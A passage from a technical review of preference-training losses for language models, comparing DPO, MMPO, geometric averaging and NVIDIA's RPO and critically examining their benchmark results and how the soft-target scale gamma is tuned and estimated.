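The last three rows come from benchmarks on which an AI judge scores a language model's answers. The weighted loss had the best RewardBench score in both settings, by 1.2 and 0.7 points. But with direct training, the ordinary loss did better on reasoning questions (97.9 against 96.0).

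For each loss, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates and reported the saved model with the best RewardBench score out of four candidates. Choosing models on the same benchmark used to compare the losses inflates all the scores somewhat, and a gap of about a point between losses could partly be due to chance.

The DPO results are too noisy to rank the three losses. The standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are about 1.7 points, more than twice the largest difference between the losses' scores, and the 95% intervals on Arena Hard are nearly ±3 points. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the weighted version as the best. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents reward models trained with the weighted loss and cites the earlier comparison as the reason for choosing it.

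Neither this study nor the offset studies tested soft targets computed from the same margins, so they don't show whether a finite stopping point would have helped or hurt.

### Geometric averaging

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, start from soft labels but change how DPO uses them. In place of the winner's probability they use a weighted geometric mean of both responses' probabilities,

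π(y_w | x)^p × π(y_l | x)^(1 − p),

and for the loser they swap the weights. They do the same for the reference model. When one takes logarithms and subtracts, the log-ratio gap becomes (2p − 1) × Delta, so the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × (2p − 1) × Delta).

The two means need normalising constants to be proper probabilities, but Furuta and colleagues treat these constants as fixed and ignore them. A target of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a target of one half gives no training signal.

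Geometric averaging effectively gives each pair its own beta. With beta at 0.3, a pair with a 60% target trains like a hard-labelled pair with beta at 0.06, and a pair with a 95% target trains like one with beta at 0.27. The 60% pair starts with a smaller gradient, but its gradient shrinks more slowly as Delta grows. At a Delta of 50, the gradient with respect to Delta has a magnitude of about 0.003 for the 60% pair and less than a millionth for the 95% pair. Geometric averaging therefore reduces the influence of uncertain pairs early in training but can increase it late in a long run.

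At u = 0, geometric averaging and a plain soft target both give a push of p − 1/2. With the same beta, optimizer and data, their first training steps would be identical. They differ only as the gaps grow, because the push from the plain soft target shrinks to zero.

Furuta and colleagues compared the methods on PaLM 2-XS, a small version of PaLM 2. The soft labels came from a larger PaLM 2 model, which judged each pair in both orders. For the hard labels, they rounded the same probabilities. They found that most pairs in the standard datasets had targets above 95%, so they generated new responses to get more close comparisons. They also built a planning dataset, Plasma Plan, and made a version of it without any targets of 80% or more. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the judge preferred each model's response to one from the larger PaLM 2 model:

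| Dataset | Before preference training | DPO, hard labels | DPO, plain soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.2 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 62.6 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 62.8 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plasma Plan | 47.7 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plasma Plan, targets below 80% | 47.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |

Geometric averaging performed best on every dataset. Plain soft labels did worse than hard labels on four of the five datasets, and much worse when all the targets were moderate. This raises doubts about MMPO, whose loss has the same form as the plain soft-label loss.

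### The case against plain soft labels

Furuta and colleagues give two reasons for these results. One is that plain soft labels cause unnecessary updates on near-ties, because the loss pushes the model toward preferring neither response. This can't happen at the start of training, when the model predicts one half and a tie produces no gradient, but it can happen later if training on other pairs has opened a gap between the two responses. The update is then useful if the responses really are equally good, and harmful if the judge has missed a difference.

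One argument against plain soft labels is that a model trained on them can predict preferences accurately and still generate poor text. A simulation illustrates this with 100 possible actions, in which higher-numbered actions have higher rewards and the training data cluster around two actions, one with a low reward. For each loss, the policy is the data distribution multiplied by exp(reward), using the reward function trained with that loss. With plain soft labels, the most probable action stayed in the low-reward cluster. With hard labels or geometric averaging, the policy concentrated on high-reward actions. A language model that always picks its most probable output would therefore do badly after plain soft-label training, even if its reward function was accurate.

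The trade-off in this simulation depends on the KL coefficient, lambda, which the policy formula implicitly sets to 1. Suppose the reference model makes a poor response five times as probable as a good one, and the good response has a reward that is 1.1 higher. With lambda at 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the good response by 3, so it still favours the poor one by 5 to 3. With lambda at 0.5, it multiplies the odds by 9 and favours the good one by 9 to 5. A loss that exaggerates the reward gap has a similar effect to a smaller lambda, so the simulation may show only that the KL penalty was too strong for an accurate reward.

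The same question about beta applies to the language model experiments. On every dataset except the Reddit summaries, Furuta and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 for plain soft labels and 0.3 for geometric averaging. They took the 0.1 from earlier work on DPO and chose the larger value to compensate for the factor of 2p − 1. Their published comparison of beta values covers only hard labels and geometric averaging.

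With plain soft labels, however, beta also determines where training stops. With a beta of 0.1 and all targets below 80%, training stops at a Delta below ln 4 / 0.1, or about 14, while hard-label DPO and geometric averaging have no limit. The plain soft-label model may simply have changed too little. Furuta and colleagues did find that it lowered the probabilities of its training responses less than hard-label DPO did. On the Reddit summaries, where all three methods used a beta of 0.5, plain soft labels did no worse than hard labels, though geometric averaging still scored about 2 points higher on roughly 1,000 test prompts.

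A finite stopping point isn't always a disadvantage. Furuta and colleagues also tested IPO, which has a finite stopping point for every pair. IPO beat all three versions of DPO on the Helpful and Harmless data but did far worse than any of them on Plasma Plan. On the Harmless data, soft-label IPO beat hard-label IPO, 81.9% to 80.4%.

Furuta and colleagues also tested how well the trained models predicted preferences on Plasma Plan pairs from unfamiliar sources. The accuracy of hard-label DPO fell from 94.0% on familiar pairs to 61.6% when GPT-4 had written one of the responses, and to 66.3% when GPT-3.5 had. Plain soft labels had the best average accuracy of the three methods. This favours them for training a separate reward model, where the developer can set the KL coefficient afterwards.

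The study has other limits. Furuta and colleagues ran each setting with a single random seed, so their significance tests measure variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The same judge labelled the training pairs, helped to choose the final saved models and determined the win rates. All the generated responses were sampled at a temperature of zero, where the predicted mismatch should do the most damage.

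A fairer test would tune beta and the learning rate separately for each loss and compare the models at equal KL. It would also use several seeds, a different judge and nonzero temperatures. If the targets are computed from ratings, the developer could vary gamma too, since doubling gamma doubles every stopping point. If plain soft labels still produced worse text at the same KL, the mismatch argument would be much more convincing. If the text was just as good, the more likely explanation would be that a beta of 0.1 had stopped training too soon.

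## What experiments with margin-based targets have found

Furuta and colleagues usually got worse results from plain soft labels than from hard ones. Kim and colleagues used the same form of loss but computed the targets from rating margins, and they got better results in most comparisons. Their largest gain was on noisy Reddit data, and their gains on cleaner data were small. Later tests of equivalent losses have not shown a consistent advantage over DPO.

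### MMPO on MT-bench

Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Google's Gemma 2B and 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B on UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. They then trained each model on preference pairs, using MMPO in some runs and ordinary DPO in others. The pairs came from UltraFeedback or, in separate Gemma runs, from SHP.

The main measure of text quality was MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight subject areas. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10, and a model's result is its average score.

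| Model and preference data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | – | 7.41 | 7.58 |

On UltraFeedback, DPO gave Gemma 7B most of the improvement, and MMPO added 0.13. For Gemma 2B, the methods differed by only 0.01. On SHP, DPO made the 7B model worse than before preference training, while MMPO improved it by 0.39. Kim and colleagues suspect that noise in human preferences explains the SHP result, which is plausible because a quarter of the dataset's pairs differ by two votes or fewer.

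A difference of 0.13 is small for this benchmark. Each result averages 160 scores, so if individual scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error of one result is about 0.16. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of that noise, but variation between training seeds adds more. Kim and colleagues report single scores without error bars or repeated seeds. They also used MT-bench to choose which saved version of each model to report, which tends to inflate the scores. The SHP difference of 0.74 is much harder to attribute to chance.

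### Filtering, label smoothing and IPO

A developer can limit the influence of doubtful pairs more simply, by dropping them. Kim and colleagues tried this with Gemma 7B, training with ordinary DPO on only the pairs whose margin exceeded a threshold:

| Data | Method | Share of pairs used | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | DPO, all pairs | 100% | 7.40 |
| | DPO, margin above 0 | 94% | 6.93 |
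| | DPO, margin above 1 | 58% | 7.03 |
| | DPO, margin above 2 | 35% | 7.07 |
| | MMPO | 100% | 7.53 |
| SHP | DPO, all pairs | 100% | 6.49 |
| | DPO, margin above 1 | 83% | 6.76 |
| | DPO, margin above 2 | 74% | 7.04 |
| | DPO, margin above 5 | 57% | 7.08 |
| | MMPO | 100% | 7.23 |

On SHP, the strictest filter recovered 0.59 points of MMPO's 0.74-point advantage. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving close pairs less influence, and a developer can get it without computing target probabilities. The remaining 0.15 points are about the size of the UltraFeedback difference.

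On UltraFeedback, dropping only the ties, 6% of the data, lowered the score by 0.47. Kim and colleagues suggest that filtering discards valuable examples, but a tie with an arbitrary winner should be among the least valuable. If they were right, the score should also have fallen as the filter removed more pairs, but it rose slightly. Variation between training runs seems a likelier cause. If it can move the score by nearly half a point, MMPO's lead of 0.13 on the same data is weak evidence that MMPO is better.

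On UltraFeedback, Kim and colleagues also tested two other ways of avoiding a target of 1. Label smoothing scored 7.12 with assumed error rates of both 10% and 20%. IPO scored 6.50, below the model's score before preference training. MMPO did better than both methods, which suggests that varying the target from pair to pair is useful. But IPO's result depends heavily on its regularisation coefficient, and we can't tell from a single score whether a different value would have helped.

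### Accuracy on RewardBench

Kim and colleagues tested how well the rewards implied by their language models ranked the response pairs in RewardBench. They also used MMPO's targets to train separate reward models. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each 7B model ranked correctly after training on UltraFeedback:

| Subset | Language model, DPO | Language model, MMPO | Reward model, hard labels | Reward model, MMPO |
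|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.6 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 59.9 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Safety | 73.7 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 77.8 |
| Reasoning | 69.0 | 75.0 | 70.2 | 64.1 |
| Prior Sets | 58.3 | 67.7 | 60.3 | 64.8 |
| Reported average | 73.0 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

Prior Sets consists of pairs from older preference datasets, including human comparisons of summaries. MMPO also had the higher averages at 2B, with 62.3 against 59.4 for the language models and 65.7 against 63.6 for the reward models. With Llama 3 8B, the language models scored 72.7 with MMPO and 71.8 without it. MMPO had the higher average in all five comparisons, which is more persuasive than any one of them.

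Results on the subsets are much less consistent. In the 7B language models, MMPO gained 6.0 points on reasoning and lost 2.6 on safety, but in the 7B reward models it lost 6.1 on reasoning and gained 3.4 on safety. Both pairs of models learned from the same ratings, so these results are not enough to conclude that soft targets help or harm either skill. Kim and colleagues say the language models trained with MMPO did better on every subset except one, where the results were comparable, but this overlooks the loss on safety.

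The language-model averages count Prior Sets at half weight, while the reward-model averages count all five subsets equally. With Prior Sets at half weight, the MMPO reward model would also score 75.6, and its lead over the hard-label reward model would shrink from 1.3 points to 0.9.

### Calibration

To test whether the predicted probabilities were realistic as well, Kim and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and averages the differences:

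ECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 80% are correct, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 65% are correct. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0, and this includes a model that always predicts 50% and is right half the time.

On Prior Sets, the 7B model had an ECE of 0.198 when trained with DPO and 0.097 when trained with MMPO, which means the typical error in confidence was about 20 percentage points with DPO and about 10 with MMPO. This is one of MMPO's largest measured advantages, and it appeared on human preferences even though the training ratings came from GPT-4.

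However, much of the fall in ECE may come from better rankings rather than more moderate confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. MMPO's accuracy on Prior Sets was 9.4 points higher than DPO's, which is almost as large as the fall in ECE. The equality doesn't hold exactly here, because the DPO model was underconfident in some bins.

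A developer can also correct a model's confidence with less computation by multiplying every predicted reward gap after training by one constant, fitted on held-out pairs. This changes the probabilities but not the rankings. Kim and colleagues compared MMPO only with an uncorrected DPO model, so their result doesn't show that soft targets calibrate a model better than this adjustment would.

### The third epoch and best-of-n selection

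Kim and colleagues tracked the 7B models over three epochs (complete passes through UltraFeedback). The average predicted reward gap on validation pairs grew gradually under both DPO and MMPO during the first two epochs, slightly faster under DPO. In the third epoch, the gap rose sharply under DPO and the model's MT-bench score fell, while under MMPO the gap stayed moderate and the score rose.

This is expected, since only MMPO's loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap. But the experiment includes only one run of each method and doesn't prove that the wider gap caused the lower score. A developer could also avoid the late decline by stopping DPO after the second epoch. Kim and colleagues selected saved models by MT-bench score, so their 7.40 for DPO presumably already avoids most of that decline. MMPO's score had dropped in the first epoch, which they attribute to underfitting, so soft targets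 may need longer training.

They looked for a related kind of overfitting in the separate reward models. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses to a question and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. A larger n offers better responses but also more chances for the reward model to pick a poor one that it overrates. The resulting MT-bench scores were:

| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
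|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, hard labels | 5.147 | 5.186 | 5.163 |
| 2B, MMPO | 5.066 | 5.106 | 5.278 |
| 7B, hard labels | 7.353 | 7.403 | 7.403 |
| 7B, MMPO | 7.347 | 7.425 | 7.447 |

The scores with MMPO rose throughout, while those with hard labels levelled off or dipped. Kim and colleagues conclude that MMPO makes reward models more robust to this kind of over-optimisation. But the 2B model trained with MMPO scored lower than its hard-label counterpart at 16 and 64 responses and higher only at 256, by 0.115. The two 7B models never differed by more than 0.044. Using either 7B reward model to choose among 16 responses raised the score by about 0.5 from the language model's original 6.84, so the choice of loss mattered far less here than selecting among responses.

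### NVIDIA's equivalent loss

The chip maker NVIDIA used a nearly identical method on a much larger model. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduces Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which trains a language model to reproduce the reward gaps that a separate reward model assigns. RPO multiplies those gaps by a coefficient, eta, in the same position as gamma. Write m for the reward model's gap, p = sigmoid(eta × m) for the target and q = sigmoid(beta × Delta) for the prediction. The loss is then the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, also called Bernoulli distributions:

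RPO loss = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

Splitting the logarithms gives

RPO loss = [−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)] − [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)].

The first bracket is MMPO's loss. The second is the target's entropy, which measures how uncertain the target is. The entropy doesn't depend on the language model, so subtracting it changes neither the gradients nor the best model. For a 73% target, the entropy is 0.58, so the lowest possible loss is 0.58 for MMPO and 0 for RPO.

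NVIDIA first trained the 340-billion-parameter model with DPO and then ran three rounds of RPO, each starting from the previous round's model and using it as the reference. The developers fixed eta at 1 and tuned beta between 0.001 and 1. Scores rose on most benchmarks:

| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench, corrected version | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
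| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of soft targets. The RPO rounds used 300,000 pairs, filtered less strictly than the 160,000 used for DPO. Also, no comparison model received the same extra rounds of DPO.

### A controlled comparison of RPO and DPO

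Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also at NVIDIA, provide a better test in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* because they compared the losses on the same data and with the same judge. Starting from Llama 3 8B and 70B, they sampled several responses to each of 120,000 prompts and scored them with NVIDIA's reward model. They chose the highest-scoring response as the winner and a random other response as the loser. They used the same reward model to evaluate the trained models, with separate prompts for tuning and testing.

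The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each trained model beat its starting point. The 8B figures are averages of three runs with 95% intervals, and the 70B figures come from single runs. The test prompts came from either the same source as the training prompts or AlpacaEval.

| Loss | 8B, same source | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, same source | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
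| RPO, Bernoulli | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| RPO, squared | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

Sun and colleagues tuned eta between 1 and 100 for RPO with the Bernoulli divergence, the version equivalent to MMPO. Its best setting was about level with DPO at 8B and slightly behind at 70B. On this judge's scale, DPO raised the 8B model's average reward by only 0.22 points. A margin of that size would give a target of 55% at an eta of 1, 90% at 10 and almost 100% at 100, so the search covered targets from very soft to almost hard.

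This result is serious evidence against the idea that margins always add useful information, but the experiment didn't include the conditions in which MMPO had done best. The same judge labelled the pairs and scored the results, so no label was wrong by the test's standard. Each model also trained for only one epoch, whereas in Kim and colleagues' experiment DPO declined in the third.

The squared version minimises (beta × Delta − eta × m)², the form that MMPO's loss approaches when gamma is very small. It performed poorly, which suggests that making every target very soft is a bad idea, at least when the labels are reliable.

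Other training choices mattered more than the loss. When Sun and colleagues generated new responses during training and had the original judge score them, the 8B RPO model's win rate on prompts from the training source rose to 78.6%. When they replaced the judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, it fell to 57.3%. Three rounds of DPO with fresh data, each starting from the previous round's model, took an 8B model from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0%. Additional rounds can produce large gains without soft targets, so the 340B model's steady improvement is even harder to credit to RPO.

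The same experiments cast doubt on MT-bench as a way to compare losses. During training, the judge's rewards and the win rate rose clearly, while MT-bench scores fluctuated too much to show a trend. The MT-bench judge was Mistral Large 2 instead of GPT-4, but much of the evidence for MMPO comes from the same questions.

### Outside tests on UltraFeedback

There seems to be no independent replication of Kim and colleagues' experiments. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses the abbreviation MMPO for a different method. The closest outside test is by Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who included RPO among the baselines in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on UltraFeedback and had a Claude model compare the answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks. RPO came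 first in only one of the six comparisons, Llama on AlpacaEval.

Viano and colleagues say that RPO is difficult to tune because its loss isn't smooth. That can't be right for NVIDIA's formula, whose curvature with respect to the predicted gap is identical to that of DPO's loss. But the formula they print has the two distributions in the opposite order, which gives a slope of

q × (1 − q) × (u − eta × m),

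where u is the predicted gap. This slope also reaches zero at the target, but it becomes tiny when the model is confidently wrong. For a 75% target and a predicted gap of −5, NVIDIA's loss pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.74 and the reversed one with a strength of 0.04. If their code follows the printed order, they tested a loss that isn't equivalent to MMPO's and is harder to train with.

Their own two methods, which also use rating differences, won the other five comparisons. One won three. It subtracts a multiple of the rating difference from the predicted gap, so it is an offset method with no finite stopping point. The other won two. It adds a squared penalty to DPO's loss when the predicted gap differs from the rating difference. With the penalty weight they chose, the gap that minimizes the loss is within 0.01 of the rating difference, so this method matches margins almost exactly.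 The results support using ratings, but they don't show whether the gap should have a finite target.

Viano and colleagues also deliberately swapped the winner's and loser's ratings in 10% or 30% of the pairs. The offset method got worse quickly with more swaps when each rating point shifted the required gap by 4, but its performance hardly changed when each point shifted the gap by 1. A large gamma would probably make MMPO similarly vulnerable. MMPO might suffer more, because swapping the ratings turns a 75% target into a 25% one, whereas the offset method still uses the original, correct label.

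### Margins without numerical ratings

If ratings are this fallible, a developer might prefer to estimate margins another way. Kim and colleagues suggest using the similarity of the two responses, assuming that near-identical texts differ little in quality. In UltraFeedback, similarity fell as GPT-4's rating difference grew, but the data were so scattered that they left the idea for future work.

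*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) argues that people score responses inconsistently even when they agree on which is better. It proposes asking an annotator which of two preferences is stronger. The model's current reward gap on the pair with the weaker preference becomes the offset for the pair with the stronger one. This offset is already in the model's reward units, so no one has to decide how to convert rating points into reward.

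In the main experiments, the method used judgments derived from UltraFeedback's ratings but not the ratings themselves. With Llama 3.2 3B and six random seeds, one version of the method predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline. The baselines included DPO with the exact rating differences as offsets and as loss weights, but not DPO with soft targets. Using only which margin was larger thus worked better than using the exact margins, perhaps because the raw rating differences were on the wrong scale for an offset.

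The most accurate version used every preference equally often as the stronger of two. It did better on weak preferences and worse on clear ones. A second version sampled the comparisons at random and so trained more on clear preferences. It was less accurate overall but produced better text. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that improving accuracy on weak preferences can reduce the quality of the model's text.

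## Choosing the scaling parameter by validation accuracy

Ratings alone don't determine gamma, so a developer has to find it by experiment. Kim and colleagues tuned it on validation accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model gives the labelled winner the higher reward. This criterion allows a fair comparison between models trained with different gammas. It is a much weaker indicator of how noisy the ratings are, and a model with higher accuracy doesn't always write better text.

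### The search and the values in MMPO

The search takes four steps.

1. *List the candidates.* For ratings from 1 to 10, a list that roughly doubles each time, such as 0.5, 1.1, 2.2 and 4.4, covers targets from soft to almost hard.
2. *Train one model with each candidate*, using the same starting model, data, beta, learning rate and number of steps.
3. *Count the correctly ordered pairs.* The model orders a held-out pair correctly if its predicted reward gap u is above 0.
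4. *Keep the gamma with the highest count.*

Suppose there are 985 held-out pairs. The model trained with a gamma of 1.1 orders 700 of them correctly (71.1%), and the one trained with 2.2 orders 690 correctly (70.1%), so the developer keeps 1.1. Training the models takes nearly all the compute, because counting only requires scoring existing responses.

Kim and colleagues ended up with these values:

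| Trained model | Ratings | Gamma | Noise scale (1/gamma) | Target for a typical pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 2.2 | 0.45 points | 90% to 98.8% |
| Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 1.1 | 0.91 points | 75% to 90% |
| Separate reward models | UltraFeedback | 0.5 | 2 points | 62% to 73% |
| Gemma, two sizes | SHP | 0.15 and 0.3 | 6.7 and 3.3 votes | 74% and 89% |

A typical pair here is one with the median margin, which is between 1 and 2 points in UltraFeedback and about 7 votes in SHP.

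The largest gamma is almost 15 times the smallest, mostly because the datasets use different units, and score differences are far larger in SHP than in UltraFeedback. A gamma of 1.1 per vote would give a 7-vote lead a target of 99.95%, which is practically a hard label. With the smaller gammas, a typical SHP pair gets about the same target as a typical UltraFeedback pair at 1.1.

Kim and colleagues don't publish the candidate gammas or the accuracy each one reached. Their plot of the target against the margin shows gammas of 0.5, 1.1, 2.2 and 4.4, which include all three values chosen for UltraFeedback, so these may have been the candidates. Ahjeong's model card for the released 7B model, *MMPO_Gemma_7b_gamma1.1_epoch3*, lists one random seed and gives no results for other gammas. Readers therefore can't tell how much higher the validation accuracy was with 1.1 than with the other candidates.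 Kim and colleagues also used MT-bench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report.

### Why accuracy can compare runs and the training loss cannot

A higher gamma trains the model towards larger reward gaps. A fair criterion shouldn't favour a model for this alone, and accuracy doesn't, because it depends only on the sign of each gap. Suppose a model predicts gaps of 0.4, 1.5 and −0.3 on three held-out pairs. Doubling all its rewards changes the gaps to 0.8, 3.0 and −0.6, and the model still has two of the three pairs right. The drawback is that accuracy ignores the size of a mistake, so a gap of −0.01 counts against the model as much as a gap of −5.

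The soft-target loss looks like an obvious alternative, because it is what training minimises. But its floor, the entropy of the target, changes with gamma. These are the values for a pair rated one point apart:

| Gamma | Target | Loss before training | Lowest possible loss | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
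| 2.2 | 90% | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 4.4 | 98.8% | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

A loss of 0.50 on such a pair is mediocre when gamma is 2.2 and impossible when gamma is 1.1. A developer who chose gamma by the lowest loss would tend to choose the largest value, whether or not the model had learned to rank responses.

Subtracting the floor, as NVIDIA's RPO loss does, creates the opposite bias. When gamma is 0, DPO training starts at the floor, so an untrained model would score better than every trained one.

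A developer can avoid both biases by scoring all the models with one fixed loss. Kruzhilov, who faced the same problem with DPO losses at different betas, computed the held-out loss with beta set to 1 for every run. The counterpart for gamma is the hard-label loss on held-out pairs, −log sigmoid(u), which doesn't contain gamma. But this loss still depends on the size of the gaps, which gamma affects, so two models with identical rankings could get quite different losses even though their accuracy is the same.

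### What the tuned value measures

Gamma doesn't measure only the noise in the ratings. Kim and colleagues trained all their UltraFeedback models on the same GPT-4 ratings, but their search gave gamma values of 2.2, 1.1 and 0.5, which correspond to noise scales of 0.45, 0.91 and 2 points. Since the ratings were the same, noisier ratings can't explain why a larger model had a larger noise scale.

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the predicted gap, which makes it a fair way to compare values of gamma but also means it can't identify a noise scale. If the predicted gap equalled gamma × m on every held-out pair, it would have the same sign as the margin m, and every positive gamma would give the same accuracy. In practice, accuracy differs because models don't match their targets on every pair. Gamma changes how much close pairs influence early training, when each pair stops influencing it,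 and how strongly a wrong label affects the model. The best gamma for accuracy therefore depends on the model, the learning rate and the length of training as well as on the ratings.

This could explain why a reward model needs a different gamma from a language model trained by DPO. The reward model produces its reward directly, while the language model has to change the probabilities of whole responses, so u may grow at different speeds in the two cases. It's less clear why a 2B language model should need twice the gamma of a 7B one. The larger model may overfit hard targets more easily and so benefit from softer ones. Alternatively, accuracy may hardly vary between 1.1 and 2.2, in which case the choice at each size may be due to chance.

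The values in the table are therefore poor evidence about how reliable GPT-4's ratings are. They are also an uncertain starting point for a different model, even one trained on the same data.

### How small a difference 985 pairs can show

The version of UltraFeedback that Kim and colleagues used has 985 test pairs. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of its measured accuracy on that many pairs is

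sqrt(0.7 × 0.3 / 985) = 0.0146,

or about 1.5 percentage points. The 70% is only an illustration, but any accuracy between 60% and 80% gives a standard error between 1.3 and 1.6 points. Testing two models on separate sets of this size would give their difference a standard error of about 2.1 points. The one-point lead in the opening example would mean very little.

Testing both models on the same pairs is more precise than using separate test sets. Some pairs are easy and others have wrong labels, and both models will usually get these right or wrong together. Only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose there are 100 such pairs in a test set of 985, and model A is right on 60 and model B on 40. A leads by 20 pairs, or 2.0 points. If the models were equally good, each of the 100 pairs would be a coin toss, and A's lead would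 have a standard error of sqrt(100) = 10 pairs, or 1.0 point. A's lead is therefore two standard errors, which is borderline evidence that A is better. The same lead on separate test sets would be only one standard error.

Even with this method, a one-point difference is hard to detect. If two models disagree on 10% of the pairs, it takes about 4,000 pairs to reduce the standard error to half a point. A developer who wants to distinguish neighbouring candidates needs a larger validation set than the one in UltraFeedback, or has to accept being unable to tell which of several gammas is best.

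The paired test also treats the two trained models as fixed. Another random seed would change the order of the training data and might reverse a small lead, and only repeated training runs can show how often this happens. Picking the best of several candidates also biases its measured accuracy upward. If four gammas are equally good and any two of the models disagree on 10% of the pairs, the best score will exceed the true accuracy by about 0.7 points on average, purely by chance. An unbiased estimate of the chosen model's accuracy requires pairs that weren't used to choose it.

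Some features of the validation pairs deserve a check as well:

- *Ties.* If ties are as common in UltraFeedback's test set as in its training set, roughly 60 of the 985 pairs are coin tosses. Dropping them from the count removes noise at no cost.
- *Wrong labels.* If 10% of the validation labels are wrong at random, a model that is truly right on a share a of the pairs has a measured accuracy of 0.1 + 0.8 × a. Every real difference between models shrinks by a fifth.
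- *The mix of margins.* About 42% of UltraFeedback pairs are at most one point apart. If a lower gamma costs 2 points of accuracy on these and adds 1.5 points on the rest, the overall accuracy stays almost exactly the same. Reporting accuracy separately for close and clear pairs would reveal the trade.

### Estimating gamma from independent choices

A developer who wants gamma to describe noise can estimate it by maximum likelihood, without training any language model. This requires pairs with ratings and, for the same pairs, separate choices between the two responses. Each choice goes to the higher-rated response with probability sigmoid(gamma × m), so setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives

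sum over all choices of m × (c − sigmoid(gamma × m)) = 0,

where c is 1 if the choice went to the higher-rated response and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose people choose the higher-rated response in 75 of 100 comparisons at a margin of 1, and in 80 of 100 at a margin of 2. Taken alone, the one-point pairs imply a gamma of ln 3 = 1.10, and the two-point pairs imply ln 4 / 2 = 0.69. The equation becomes

(75 − 100 × sigmoid(gamma)) + 2 × (80 − 100 × sigmoid(2 × gamma)) = 0,

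and its solution is a gamma of about 0.80. This predicts 69 choices out of 100 at a margin of 1 and 83 at a margin of 2. Neither prediction matches the data exactly, but with 100 choices at each margin, misses of this size could easily be chance. The standard error of gamma is about 0.11, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.57 to 1.02. Two hundred choices would be enough to rule out 2.2.

With ten times as many choices in the same proportions, chance would no longer explain the misses. The share of choices favoring the higher-rated response rises more slowly with the margin than any single gamma allows, as it would if people made errors at the same rate at every margin. A gamma of 2.3 with a 19% error rate fits both shares exactly. At a margin of 4, it predicts a share of 81%, while a gamma of 0.80 without errors predicts 96%. The developer should also collect a few choices at larger margins,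 which would distinguish between the two explanations.

The preference labels in UltraFeedback can't replace these choices. Kim and colleagues pick the higher-rated response as the winner, so c is 1 on every pair that isn't a tie. The likelihood therefore keeps rising with gamma, and the estimate is infinite. This happens only because the labels agree with the ratings they came from. SHP's labels have the same problem because they come from the votes.

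Independent choices cost money, but estimating one gamma is much cheaper than estimating a probability for each pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating a single pair's preference probability to within 10 percentage points takes 81 to 97 judgments at 95% confidence, or 28 to 34 at 75% confidence, if the true probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. They call this workload unacceptable for a whole dataset. One choice per pair is enough to estimate a single gamma, because the estimate uses the choices from all pairs.

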